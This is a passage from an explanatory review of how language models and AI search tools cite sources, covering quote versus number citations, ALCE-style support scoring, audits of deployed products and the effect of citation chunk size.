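The first premise holds only when there is such a list. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that several methods for generating citations rely on closed collections and do not address web addresses that a model makes up. A real source can also be unreliable. When someone asked GopherCite what the lines on your palm mean, it answered "It means you are a heartless pig" and quoted a real web page that was evidently meant as a joke. The raters rejected the answer, but no validity check would have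 rejected it, because the quote came from a real page.

Rejecting a label also leaves a claim without a source. The software then has to delete the claim, show it without a citation or ask the model to try again. Constrained decoding can avoid this by blocking every label above N, but then nobody will find out when the model's first choice was a passage that does not exist. Suppose that the model, answering the bridge question, assigns 60% to [4], 30% to [2] and 10% to [3]. Blocking [4] raises [2] to 75% and [3] to 25%. Every citation is now valid, but a quarter of the time it will point to [3], the passage about the cost of the repairs.

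The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't show that the model named the right source. A program that ignored the question and picked one of the three bridge passages at random would always pass the range check, but it would cite the wrong passage two times out of three.

A low rate of invalid labels is only mildly reassuring. In the veterinary study, at most 2.1% of any model's citations had a source ID that did not exist, and for five of the six models the figure was 0.5% or less. Those IDs were long strings, so a mistake in writing one would nearly always produce an ID that was not on the list. A mistake in a bare number usually produces another valid label, so a study of bare numbers could find fewer invalid labels even if the models made just as many mistakes.

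### Errors that give a warning

One argument for quotes is that software can detect copying errors. If a model changes a word, the string match fails, and the software can flag the citation or ask for a new one. A wrong number that is within range does not trigger an error in this way. *OpenNovelty* describes a system that flags every quote it cannot verify. If the system has judged that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty but has no verified quote to support this, it automatically withdraws the judgement.

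The veterinary results are a good example because each citation had both line numbers and an excerpt. For Mistral Small 4, 49.7% of excerpts appeared word for word somewhere in the cited source, but only 41.5% did so on the cited lines. So in roughly 8% of its citations, the model copied real words from the cited source but gave the wrong lines. The figure is between 5% and 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.5% for GPT-5.4. Some of these citations may be off by only a line or two, but Kartáč and colleagues do not report the distance. Without the excerpts, a simple range check would have missed all of these errors.

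Other ways of catching a wrong but valid reference are not very reliable. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested language models as checkers of legal citations. Its hard examples were citations changed to point to another page of the same court case. The models tended to accept these because the page still concerned the same dispute, and often the same statute. In the basic version of the test, GPT-4o caught the most changed citations (60.6%) but also objected to 34.9% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest (36.5%) and objected to only 4.1% of the correct ones.

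Most of these hard cases contained verbatim quotes attributed to the cited authority. Searching the cited page for the quoted words takes almost no compute and should expose many of the swaps.

A failed match is an unreliable sign of fabrication, though. In the veterinary study, 5.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts had no exact match in the source, but only 0.2% of all its excerpts were fabricated. About 29 out of 30 failed matches came from formatting, an ellipsis or a faithful paraphrase. For Mistral Small 4, nearly three in ten failed matches were fabrications. Looser matching reduces false alarms, but it also misses errors like the wrong month in the bridge quote.

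A string match also can't detect when the model has accurately copied the wrong sentence. Asked when cars could use the bridge again, a model might quote "The repairs cost £4.2 million" from passage 3. The match would succeed, although the mistake is the same as citing [3]. The match does detect copying errors, but a model that writes only a number can't make them. So part of the advantage of quotes is that a match can detect errors that quoting introduces.

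Quotes work better when the model also has to name the source, as in the veterinary study, because an error in either the quote or the source label then shows up as a mismatch.

### When software guarantees the wording

Defenders of citing by number reply that the argument about warnings applies only to quotes that the model copies freely. Constrained decoding and lookup both ensure that the quoted words appear in the source, so software has no misquote to detect.

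Suppose a model has misread passage 2 and claims that cars returned in November. If it copies freely, it may write "Cars returned in November", and the failed match will draw attention to the claim. Under constrained decoding, once it has written "Cars returned in", it has to write "October". The quote then passes any check that looks only at wording, although it contradicts the model's claim. Lookup would have the same effect, because it would print passage 2 verbatim. Both methods guarantee a match rate of 100%, so the rate doesn't measure how well the model read the source.

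Software could keep some of the warning by recording Z, the share of probability the model gave to allowed tokens at each step. A very low Z mid-quote would mean that the model was about to write something that isn't in the source. Software could also let the model copy freely and record any mismatch before replacing the quote with the source's wording.

Menick and colleagues compared two systems that guaranteed verbatim quotes, which they used only as baselines for GopherCite. Both systems prompted the underlying model with examples instead of training it further. The test used 121 questions from ELI5, a dataset taken from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In the first system, the model wrote an answer and then a quote under constrained decoding. Human raters judged 20.7% of its responses both plausible and supported (90% confidence interval 14.6% to 26.8%). In the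 second, the model wrote only an answer, and software then picked the stretch of source text whose words overlapped most with it. This system scored 42.1% (34.7% to 49.5%), and the two intervals do not overlap.

It looks as if letting the model choose the quote halved the score, but the comparison is not clean:

- The prompts differed, so the answers did too. An implausible answer counted as a failure regardless of its evidence.
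- The software selected two more sentences of evidence than the answer contained, and longer evidence has more chance of including what a rater needs.
- The second system produced eight responses from different search results and kept the one with the second-highest overlap. Menick and colleagues chose this rule because it had earned the best ratings in development, and they describe no such selection for the constrained quotes.
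- Their constrained decoding was an unfinished prototype. When they later trained GopherCite with it, they still had to penalise responses whose quote did not match the source.

Validity can hardly explain the gap, since both systems were built to show only genuine source text. The 20.7% score is more useful because it shows that nearly four out of five responses failed even though software had limited the quotes to real wording. The format was not the obstacle either, since GopherCite reached 66.9% on the same questions after further training and with a second model picking the best of 16 drafts.

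### References recalled from memory

None of these checks works for references a model recalls from memory, so verifying them requires looking up each work in outside databases.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 references from ten models in four academic fields against three scholarly databases. The share that the databases could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. The databases have gaps, and 8 of 75 references counted as invented turned out to be real. Every model did worse when the prompt asked for recent works instead of seminal ones.

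Recent and obscure works appear less often in training text, which probably explains much of this. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, checked 100 computer science references from GPT-4.1 by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. The model reproduced details more accurately for works with more citations, and beyond about 1,200 citations it was close to word-perfect. One invented reference, on a marketing topic, combined authors, part of a title and a journal name from different real publications.

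This makes it harder to decide whether a reference exists than whether a numbered citation does, since a number is either on the list or not. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, checked authors, title, venue, year and digital identifier separately in 108,000 references from nine open-weight models. The models did worst on authors, which were right in about 20% of references at best. No model got every field right in more than 10.5% of its references, and accuracy fell when the prompt asked for more references at once. These models are fairly small, and newer ones may well do better.

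A reference's format doesn't show whether the cited work exists. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) told four models to cite only works from a given span of years. Only 1.5% of Claude Sonnet's references were dated outside the span, but the share that the databases confirmed fell from 38.1% to 11.9%. Across all models and prompts, the confirmed share never exceeded 47.5%.

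Many of the remaining references resembled a real work too closely for the software to classify them as fabricated, but not closely enough to confirm them as real. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real. They could not tell whether the other 15 were real.

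## Whether the cited source supports the claim

After software confirms that a cited passage exists, someone still has to judge whether it supports the claim. Gao and colleagues take their definition of support from a framework called "attributable to identified sources", which requires the statement to be true based solely on the cited text. The judge must therefore set aside everything else they know.

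Suppose the resident reads "Cars could use the bridge again from October 2021 [1]". The claim is true and passage 1 exists, but the passage covers only the closure in 2019, so it doesn't support the claim. A cited source can also support a false claim, as happened with GopherCite's answer about Red Bull.

A source can also be relevant to a claim without supporting it. Passage 3 is about the same bridge and the same repair, and a resident who only glances at it might be satisfied, but it contains no date. This is the common failure in systems people use, where the link works and the page is on the right subject but doesn't contain the claim.

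A passage can also support only part of a sentence. In "Cars returned in October 2021, and 9,000 now cross the bridge every day [2]," one fact comes from passage 2 and the other has no source. Some scoring rules give such a citation half a point, and others give it none.

### How ALCE scores support

ALCE gives it nothing. Its entailment model, written φ, takes two texts and returns 1 if the first establishes the second and 0 if it does not. For a statement sᵢ with a list Cᵢ of cited passages, citation recall is:

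recall(sᵢ) = 1 if Cᵢ is not empty and φ(all passages in Cᵢ joined together, sᵢ) = 1, and 0 otherwise

An answer's recall is the average of its statements' scores. A sentence with no citation scores zero, even if it doesn't need one, such as "I'm happy to help". Gao and colleagues accepted this because almost every sentence their models wrote did need a citation.

Joining the passages lets several sources together support a sentence. For example, "Cars returned in October 2021 after a repair that cost £4.2 million [2][3]" has a recall of 1, although neither passage alone supports the whole sentence.

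Citation precision looks for citations that add nothing. A citation c is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

(a) φ(c, sᵢ) = 0, so the passage does not establish the statement alone

(b) φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1, so the other passages establish it without c

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0.

In the paper's example, a statement cites [2][4][5], and the three passages together establish it. To score [2], the entailment model first checks whether passage 2 alone establishes the statement. If it does, [2] is precise. If it doesn't, the model checks whether passages 4 and 5 together are enough. If they are, [2] is irrelevant. If they aren't, the statement needs passage 2, so [2] is precise. The model scores [4] and [5] the same way. If only [2] is irrelevant, the precision for this statement is 2/3.

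Without the requirement that recall be 1, three useless citations would all count as precise. If three passages together fail to establish a statement, any two of them will normally fail as well, so condition (b) does not hold for any of the three.

Requiring exactly one citation per statement makes recall and precision always equal, because both then depend on whether that one passage establishes the statement. If a system scores about 73 on each, both scores reflect the same test.

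ALCE allows more citations than the minimum needed to support a statement. If passages 2 and 4 each fully support the statement, both citations count as precise. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because people often cite more than one source for an important claim, such as medical advice.

Citation precision works poorly when passages support only part of a statement. For example, a statement with two facts might cite passages 2 and 4, which both contain the first fact, and passage 5, which contains the second. Passage 2 does not support the whole statement alone, and [4][5] support it without [2], so [2] counts as irrelevant. By the same reasoning, [4] counts as irrelevant because [2][5] are enough. Precision is therefore 1/3, even though deleting both citations would remove all the evidence for the first fact.

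*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) uses a rule that avoids this. Human judges rate whether each citation gives the claim full, partial or no support. A citation is precise if it gives full support. It is also precise if it gives partial support and the citations fully support the claim together but not individually. All three citations in the example pass. Gao and colleagues could not automate this rule, because no existing model could recognise partial support and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it.

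Later work uses a general language model for this check anyway. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training models to write research reports, has a model rate the combined evidence for each claim as full, partial or no support, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The sentence about the 9,000 cars would earn 0.5. A claim with no citation loses marks only if the model decides it needed one.

### How well the automatic judge agrees with people

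ALCE's entailment model, TRUE, has 11 billion parameters and was trained on text pairs that people had labelled. To test it, Gao and colleagues paid workers to judge three systems' answers to a random sample of questions from ELI5 and from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. The model agreed with the workers 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision.

Partial support explains much of the difference. The workers agreed with only 66.1% of the model's "irrelevant" labels, so about a third of those labels were false alarms.

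The model's averages are much more reliable than its individual verdicts, because its mistakes run in both directions and partly cancel out. These are the average recall scores:

| System | ASQA: people | ASQA: model | ELI5: people | ELI5: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 74.7 | 75.3 | 50.8 | 52.8 |
| ChatGPT, best of four answers | 79.3 | 83.9 | 59.7 | 63.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 51.6 | 50.3 | 13.4 | 13.6 |

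The middle row is the exception. That system wrote four answers to each question and kept the one that TRUE scored highest for recall. On ASQA, this raised TRUE's score by 8.6 points and the workers' score by 4.6. When the same model selects and grades the answers, it also selects answers that it has mistakenly scored too high.

A system can also score very well by copying. Gao and colleagues used the top search result as the answer, with a citation to itself, and it scored 99.4 on both recall and precision. The first two sentences alone scored 98.7, but they contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. A verbatim quote also supports itself, so a support score means little unless the claim and the evidence are separate texts.

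### The 2023 results

When given five passages and told to cite them, the early 2023 version of ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6 on ASQA and 51.1 on ELI5. GPT-4's recall on ELI5 was 44.0 with five passages and 48.5 with twenty. So the cited passages did not fully support about half of what the best models wrote on ELI5.

The system that answered from memory and had passages attached afterwards did much worse, with a citation recall of 26.7 on ASQA. Its answers were nearly as good, containing 38.3% of the expected short answers, against 40.4% for the version that read the passages first. On ELI5, the answers from memory scored higher for correctness (18.6 against 12.0), but their citation recall was less than a third as high (15.5 against 51.1).

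Gao and colleagues read some of these answers and found that the model often wrote correct statements that did not resemble any of the retrieved passages, so the matching program had little to attach. The result does not prove that citations added afterwards must be poor, because this program attached only one passage to each sentence, chosen for similarity, while the other system could cite up to three.

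### What newer models score

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, scored newer models with the same entailment model. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7 on ASQA and 49.8 on ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists in many fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.2 and 53.8.

ChatGPT's 2023 results on ASQA work out to an F1 of 73.0. The apparent lack of progress in the three years since is not reliable evidence that models failed to improve, because the tests differ. More than a third of the ASQA questions in the newer study came with documents that did not contain an answer, and the right response was to decline.

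A second, more informative measurement in the same study used GPT-5.5 to split each answer into single facts and TRUE to compare each fact with all five documents at once. TRUE found no support for 38.0% of GPT-5.5's facts and 40.9% of Claude's. Given TRUE's error rate, some of these verdicts must be wrong, but probably not most. When none of the documents supports a fact, the model's mistake was writing the claim, since no citation by number or quote could support it.

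Yan and colleagues blame the number of ways to assign documents to claims. With n documents and m claims, each claim can cite any non-empty set of documents, which gives (2ⁿ − 1)ᵐ combinations. For five documents and ten claims, that is about 8 × 10¹⁴. This figure overstates the difficulty, since a model that cites as it writes has only 31 options at each claim.

Their remedy is to select the evidence before writing the answer. A small trained model reads the documents and lists the points they support, each with its document numbers. A second model then turns each point into a sentence with those numbers attached. If the list is empty, the system declines to answer. With this first step, GPT-5.5's citation F1 on ASQA rose from 70.7 to 92.3, and its share of unsupported facts fell from 38.0% to 7.2%.

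As support improved, GPT-5.5's score for correct answers fell from 66.2 to 61.4 on ASQA and from 46.7 to 32.9 on ExpertQA, and the first model lost supporting evidence in about 15% of cases. Part of the gain in support therefore comes from answering less.

### Finding the document and finding the words

Since FullCite answers contain both a label and a quote, they seem well suited to showing which of the two models find harder. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* reports scores for both under prompting alone, constrained decoding, and replacement of each quote with its closest match in the source. Each cell gives the F1 for documents, then the F1 for snippets:

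| Strategy and model | ASQA | BioASQ (biomedical) | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, Qwen3-8B | 33.87 / 12.80 | 58.08 / 6.18 | 56.42 / 5.56 |
| Prompting, Gemma 3 12B | 18.16 / 12.42 | 36.57 / 28.84 | 42.15 / 16.01 |
| Constrained, Qwen3-8B | 74.59 / 55.11 | 43.37 / 17.35 | 65.80 / 27.23 |
| Constrained, Gemma 3 12B | 39.43 / 29.99 | 38.91 / 20.76 | 56.06 / 27.34 |
| Replacement, Qwen3-8B | 80.98 / 61.87 | 49.25 / 24.23 | 53.92 / 28.44 |
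| Replacement, Gemma 3 12B | 53.17 / 41.80 | 43.37 / 20.90 | 44.18 / 30.13 |

The document score is higher in every cell, but these numbers are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that finding the document is the easier task, though that conclusion may well be true.

The document score was almost certain to be higher than the snippet score, since a model can easily cite the right document with the wrong snippet, but the reverse is rare.

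The document score compares all documents cited in an answer with the annotated set, regardless of which claim each label follows, whereas the snippet score compares the wording with annotated snippets. For ASQA and ExpertQA, GPT-5.4-mini extracted these snippets and the researchers then reviewed them.

ASQA hardly tested whether models could choose the right document. It averages 1.61 documents per question, and the researchers kept only documents that directly contained evidence, so there seem to have been few wrong ones to choose. On BioASQ, a model that cites two of five correct documents and nothing else has a precision of 100 and a recall of 40. Its F1 is 57, close to the 58 that Qwen3-8B scored with prompting.

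The low document scores under prompting are also more likely due to missing citations than to wrong ones. Qwen3-8B scored 33.87 on ASQA, but with fewer than two documents per question on average, choosing the wrong document can hardly explain that score. On yes/no questions in BioASQ, the citation rate was 35.6% with prompting and 91.5% with replacement.

The improvement from the other two strategies also calls for some caution, because the scores seem to leave out refusals, which the system returned after repeatedly failing to produce a valid citation. On ASQA, 41.7% of responses under replacement and 56.6% under constrained decoding were refusals. If every refusal had scored zero, the two models could have averaged at most 58 for documents under replacement, but they averaged 67.

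To measure support directly, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rate how well each snippet supported its claim on a scale from 1 to 5, and two of them rated 50 examples by hand. GPT-5.4 gave high average ratings to all three strategies, including those with low snippet scores, so a snippet can evidently support a claim even if it differs from the annotated one.

### The pull of the first documents

With prompting, 81.8% of BioASQ citations went to the first two of five documents, about twice the 40% that an even spread would give. The first document alone received 55.3%. The share going to the first two was similar with constrained decoding (83.9%) and replacement (82.3%).

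If all five documents contain evidence, these citations may all be valid, and the only harm is that the reader doesn't learn about the other three. The habit would do more harm if the fourth document contained the answer and the first contained only something similar.

Search engines put better pages first, which makes it hard to tell whether position itself causes such patterns. *CITECHOICE* (2026) separated the two by replaying recorded searches with the results in a different order. In the original searches, the share of results that models cited fell by 42.3 percentage points from rank 1 to rank 5. Moving a result above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.9), and in a further 56 pairs the estimated effect was zero (−5.4 to 5.4). Larger moves seemed to matter more, but the evidence is only ten swaps across the whole list,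 which raised the chance by 30 points.

A page's position in the search results only weakly predicts whether ChatGPT cites it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, ran 80 queries 20 times each through two versions of ChatGPT's web search. In a random pair of one cited and one uncited page from the same run, the cited page ranked higher about 56% of the time with GPT-5.3 and 62% with GPT-5.5, compared with 50% by chance. Pages below position 15 were still cited 24% and 19% of the time, respectively.

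Small open models may be more susceptible to the order of evidence. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) shuffled pieces of evidence and estimated how much each contributed to the answer. With four pieces of evidence for an ambiguous question, the first contributed 59% in Llama 3.1 8B and 55% in GPT-OSS-20B, more than double the 25% expected from an even split. Differences in the quality of the evidence cannot explain this, since the order was random. But the experiment measured influence on the answer, and a model may not cite the evidence that influenced it most.

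For BioASQ, then, position is a plausible cause of the skew, but FullCite's researchers would have had to shuffle the documents to establish it.

### Audits of systems in use

Benchmarks supply the documents. In a deployed product, the system finds its own, and researchers can only examine what comes out.

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had human judges check whether citations supported the claims in answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The judges found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. NeevaAI has since closed and the other products have changed a lot, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

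*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025) reports a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of 1,600 queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Ordinary Google searches for the same excerpts returned the original article among the first three results. The 60% is not a rate of unsupported claims, because the task was to identify the source of a given quote and there was no claim to support.

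Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach more than two billion people by the company's count. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews, with a median of eight references each. A language model split them into single claims and compared 98,020 of these with the text of the cited pages. It judged 11.0% to be unsupported, in three ways:

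- No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims. One overview named AXS as a seller of Coachella tickets, which may be true, but none of its references mentioned AXS.
- A cited page contradicted 2.7%. One overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, while a page it cited explained that the crew would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- The cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

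Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts from the automatic checker. Missing and changed pages are a larger source of doubt. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the references. If those pages supported every claim that might rest on them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated this share, because their pages had often changed by the time the software fetched them.

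The 11% figure may also understate how often readers who click the link beside a claim in Google's overviews fail to find the claim there. The checker compared each claim with all of an overview's references together, so a claim passed if any of the eight pages supported it, even if the link beside it led to a different page.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked links one at a time. They had 14 models write research reports on 130 queries, using a search agent that they built themselves, so the results describe the models and not the companies' own research products. For each pair of sentence and link, they checked whether the page opened, whether it was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model made the last two judgements. These are six of the results:

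| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Only one of 2,159 link checks failed for GPT-5.4, and nearly all of its links led to relevant pages, but fewer than half of the pages supported the sentence that cited them. Here, a working link to a relevant page is very weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

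When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the support score fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have many pages to combine. That is plausible, but they do not report how many citations each score is based on, and the samples for the shortest searches may have been small, given values such as 80.0% next to 100.0%.

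The absolute scores are probably too low, for two reasons. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding sentences without links, including some the model may not have meant to cite. The judge also considered each link alone, so a sentence that needed two sources failed twice, whereas ALCE would have combined the sources and passed it. Judging links separately also partly explains why these scores look so much worse than those for Google's overviews, which were judged against pooled references.

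### Why the audits cannot settle the question of format

The products in these audits cite mainly by link or number, so there is no group of verbatim quotes to compare those citations with. The products also differ in their models, search tools, page lengths and number of citations, any of which could change the share of unsupported claims. Onweller and colleagues wrote software that recognises bracketed numbers, footnotes and ordinary links, but they do not report separate scores for each.

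The audits also don't show what quoting would have changed. A model that had to quote a sentence about AXS from the cited page would have found none. It might then have dropped the claim, which would raise the support score, or kept it and quoted a sentence about Coachella tickets in general, which would leave the score unchanged.

Some of the web addresses in Google's references include a text fragment, a few words from the page that make the browser jump to the matching passage. These addresses therefore work as both a link and a short quote. Xu and colleagues gave the fragments to their checker as a hint, but it judged the claims against the full pages. Their published data might still be enough to work out how often the fragment alone supports the claim.

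## How much text each number should stand for

Whether a short extract supports a claim on its own often depends on the sentences around it. Suppose a resident asks when engineers strengthened the Tarn Street bridge, and a local history page contains these three sentences:

> The Tarn Street bridge is the town's oldest road crossing. It opened in 1931. Engineers strengthened it in 1968 so that it could carry lorries.

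The answer is in the third sentence, but only the first sentence names the bridge. If every sentence has its own number, [3] leads to a statement about an unnamed "it", which doesn't establish the claim because the page may describe other bridges too. Citing [1][3] or the range [1-3] does establish it, though the range also includes an opening date the resident didn't ask for. If one number covers the whole paragraph, the model can't leave out the name. The same is true if one number covers the whole page, but then the resident has to search the page for the answer.

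Numbering smaller pieces of text makes a citation by number more like a quote. If each sentence has its own number, looking it up shows the reader exactly what a one-sentence quote would show. Smaller pieces also make the model's choice harder. If the model can cite ranges of sentences, a 160-sentence document has 160 × 161 / 2 = 12,880 possible ranges. Picking one takes just under 14 bits, which is nearly twice as many as picking a single sentence but still far fewer than picking a quote that can start and end anywhere.

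A cited sentence can include irrelevant text and still lack context the reader needs. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the year goes on to list irrelevant threats to "the reef" and never names the reef. The paper's annotators therefore cite the first part of that sentence together with the nearest earlier clause that names the reef.

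In their 800 annotated examples, one whole sentence was the right citation in only 15% of cases. Part of a sentence was enough in 35%, and the other 50% needed several separate pieces. The researchers chose their material to include all three types, and some of it came from a dataset of questions that combine several facts, so these shares don't describe ordinary questions.

### Sentence ranges in LongCite

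In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to cite numbered sentences in long documents. The models can cite one sentence or a range, such as [6-8] for the sixth to eighth sentences.

To train the models, the researchers needed answers with accurate sentence citations, and they had another model, GLM-4, produce them from coarse to fine:

1. GLM-4 reads a document and writes a question and an answer.
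2. Software uses the answer to search the document for relevant chunks of 128 tokens, and GLM-4 adds chunk numbers to the answer.
3. Software joins each cited chunk to its neighbours, so that no sentence is cut off, and numbers the complete sentences. GLM-4 then narrows the citation down to a range of sentences, or reports that it found nothing relevant.
4. Software discards any example in which fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation.

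This produced 44,600 examples. The researchers tested the trained models on LongBench-Cite, their own benchmark of 1,000 questions in English and Chinese. It scores citation recall and precision much as ALCE does, but uses GPT-4o as the judge and gives credit for partial support. It also reports citation length, because a model could otherwise score well by citing the whole document.

| Model | Citation F1 | Average tokens per citation |
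|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | 85 |
| LongCite-9B | 69.2 | 91 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.2 | 132 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 220 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.4 | 174 |

These models are now old, but at the time it was striking that an 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o while citing less than half as much text each time. Contiguous ranges seem to have helped. When the researchers built training data by retrieving single sentences, they got scattered citations such as [3][7][15]. A model trained on that data scored 50.1 on one part of the benchmark, compared with 63.6 for LongCite-9B.

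Cited sentences that don't name their subject were a problem here too. On the same part of the benchmark, human annotators gave LongCite-8B's citations an F1 of 82.6, while GPT-4o gave them 67.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lower scores to cited sentences with unclear references such as "he", "she" or "our method". The human annotators were apparently more willing to work out what these referred to.

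In a direct comparison of label sizes, GLM-4 read the same documents with either numbered 128-token chunks or numbered sentences, and scored 51.6 with chunks and 65.4 with sentences. Sentences may have done better because they let the model decide where a citation starts and ends, rather than because the labels were finer. The chunks often cut sentences in half, and the citations GLM-4 built from sentences averaged 169 tokens, which is longer than a chunk.

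### Chunks of one to 32 sentences

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Four open models, with 8, 20, 70 and 120 billion parameters, answered the 585 English questions in LongBench-Cite. Software split each document into numbered chunks of k consecutive sentences, where k was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The model always received the complete document, so k changed only the labels.

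A larger chunk brings more text with every citation, which by itself makes support more likely. To separate the two effects, the researchers calculated a citation volume for each statement:

V = number of chunks cited × k

A statement that cites eight single sentences and one that cites a single chunk of eight sentences both have V = 8. The researchers grouped the statements by range of V and compared chunk sizes only within each range. They excluded statements that cited no text, one sentence, or 64 or more sentences, leaving 47,297 of 60,976. Another language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, scored the citations.

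The main comparison covers four ranges, from 4–7 sentences to 32–63, for each of the four models. In all 16 combinations, citation F1 peaked at a coarser setting than the finest one available. The peak was at chunks of 4 or 8 sentences in 12 combinations and at 16 or 32 in the other four. The gain over the finest setting ran from 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with one lower range added:

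| Sentences cited (V) | Finest setting: F1 | Best setting: F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | k = 1: 0.506 | k = 2: 0.588 | 16.2% |
| 4–7 | k = 1: 0.507 | k = 4: 0.687 | 35.5% |
| 8–15 | k = 1: 0.372 | k = 8: 0.667 | 79.3% |
| 16–31 | k = 2: 0.398 | k = 4: 0.677 | 70.1% |
| 32–63 | k = 4: 0.495 | k = 32: 0.688 | 39.0% |

The finest setting differs between rows because the models rarely listed dozens of sentences one by one.

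Chunk size had little effect on whether the answers were right. Over all statements, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.719 for correctness with single sentences and 0.724 at the chunk size that gave its best citations. The other three models' scores changed by between −2.3% and +4.4%. Some volume ranges show drops of 14% to 22%, but these are hard to interpret because correctness is scored for a whole answer, and its statements can fall in several ranges.

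Wang and colleagues think single-sentence labels separate a subject from what the text says about it. In their example, the model correctly answers a question about a family relationship but cites the sentence that names Alberic III and misses the ones that state the relationship.

The best chunk size also varied with the task. With 16 to 31 sentences cited, Llama 3.3 70B did best with chunks of 4 on questions that combine facts from different places, and with chunks of 16 on summaries of government reports, where the evidence spans paragraphs.

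Label size can change which model looks best. In the same range of volumes, GPT-OSS-120B came last of the four models at k = 2 and first at k = 16, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from second place to last.

### Does the scoring favour long chunks?

Precision in this study is the share of cited chunks that contain something relevant. Suppose one sentence in a run of eight supports a statement. The model's precision is 1/8 if it cites the run as eight separate sentences and 1 if it cites the run as a single chunk. Recall is 1 either way, so treating the run as one chunk raises F1 from 0.22 to 1, although the reader gets the same eight sentences.

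This may also explain much of the conflict with LongCite, which counts a range such as [6-8] as one citation. Models in the newer study could also write ranges, but its formula counts every chunk in a range separately. When each label covers only one sentence, precision therefore falls each time the model also cites a neighbouring sentence.

Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection and offer two replies. One is that the way precision counts chunks can't raise recall, because the judge reads all the cited text together. In 15 of the 16 combinations, recall peaked at a finer setting than the coarsest. It would not fall as the chunks grow if coarse labels were simply easier to score well on.

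That is good evidence that chunks can be too long, but the disputed claim is that single sentences are too short. That claim depends on whether recall rises when chunks grow beyond the finest setting. Recall did rise in nine of the 16 combinations, and at least part of the F1 gain there looks real. In the other seven, recall was already highest at the finest setting, so the F1 gain must have come from precision, which is the suspect measure. Precision changed a lot in any case. For GPT-OSS-120B, with 16 to 31 sentences cited, it rose from 0.31 at k = 2 to 0.85 at k = 16.

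The researchers also reply that a model could get perfect precision at k = 1 by citing only the best sentence, but the models didn't do that. With 8 to 15 sentences cited, the models listed about nine per statement, and only 30% to 39% of those were relevant. The researchers infer that models naturally work with stretches longer than a sentence.

But the range guarantees this result. A statement with one cited sentence has V = 1, so the analysis excludes it, and only statements with at least eight cited sentences can enter the 8–15 range at k = 1. Llama 3.3 70B produced 339 such statements, compared with 1,253 that cited two or three sentences.

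A wider problem is that sorting by volume matches the amount of text but not the difficulty of the claims. At k = 8, any statement with a single citation has V = 8, even if one sentence would be enough to support it. At k = 1, the statements in the same range are those for which the model cited eight or more sentences, which may well reflect harder claims or careless citation. In four of the five rows of the table above, the best result came from statements that cited exactly one chunk.

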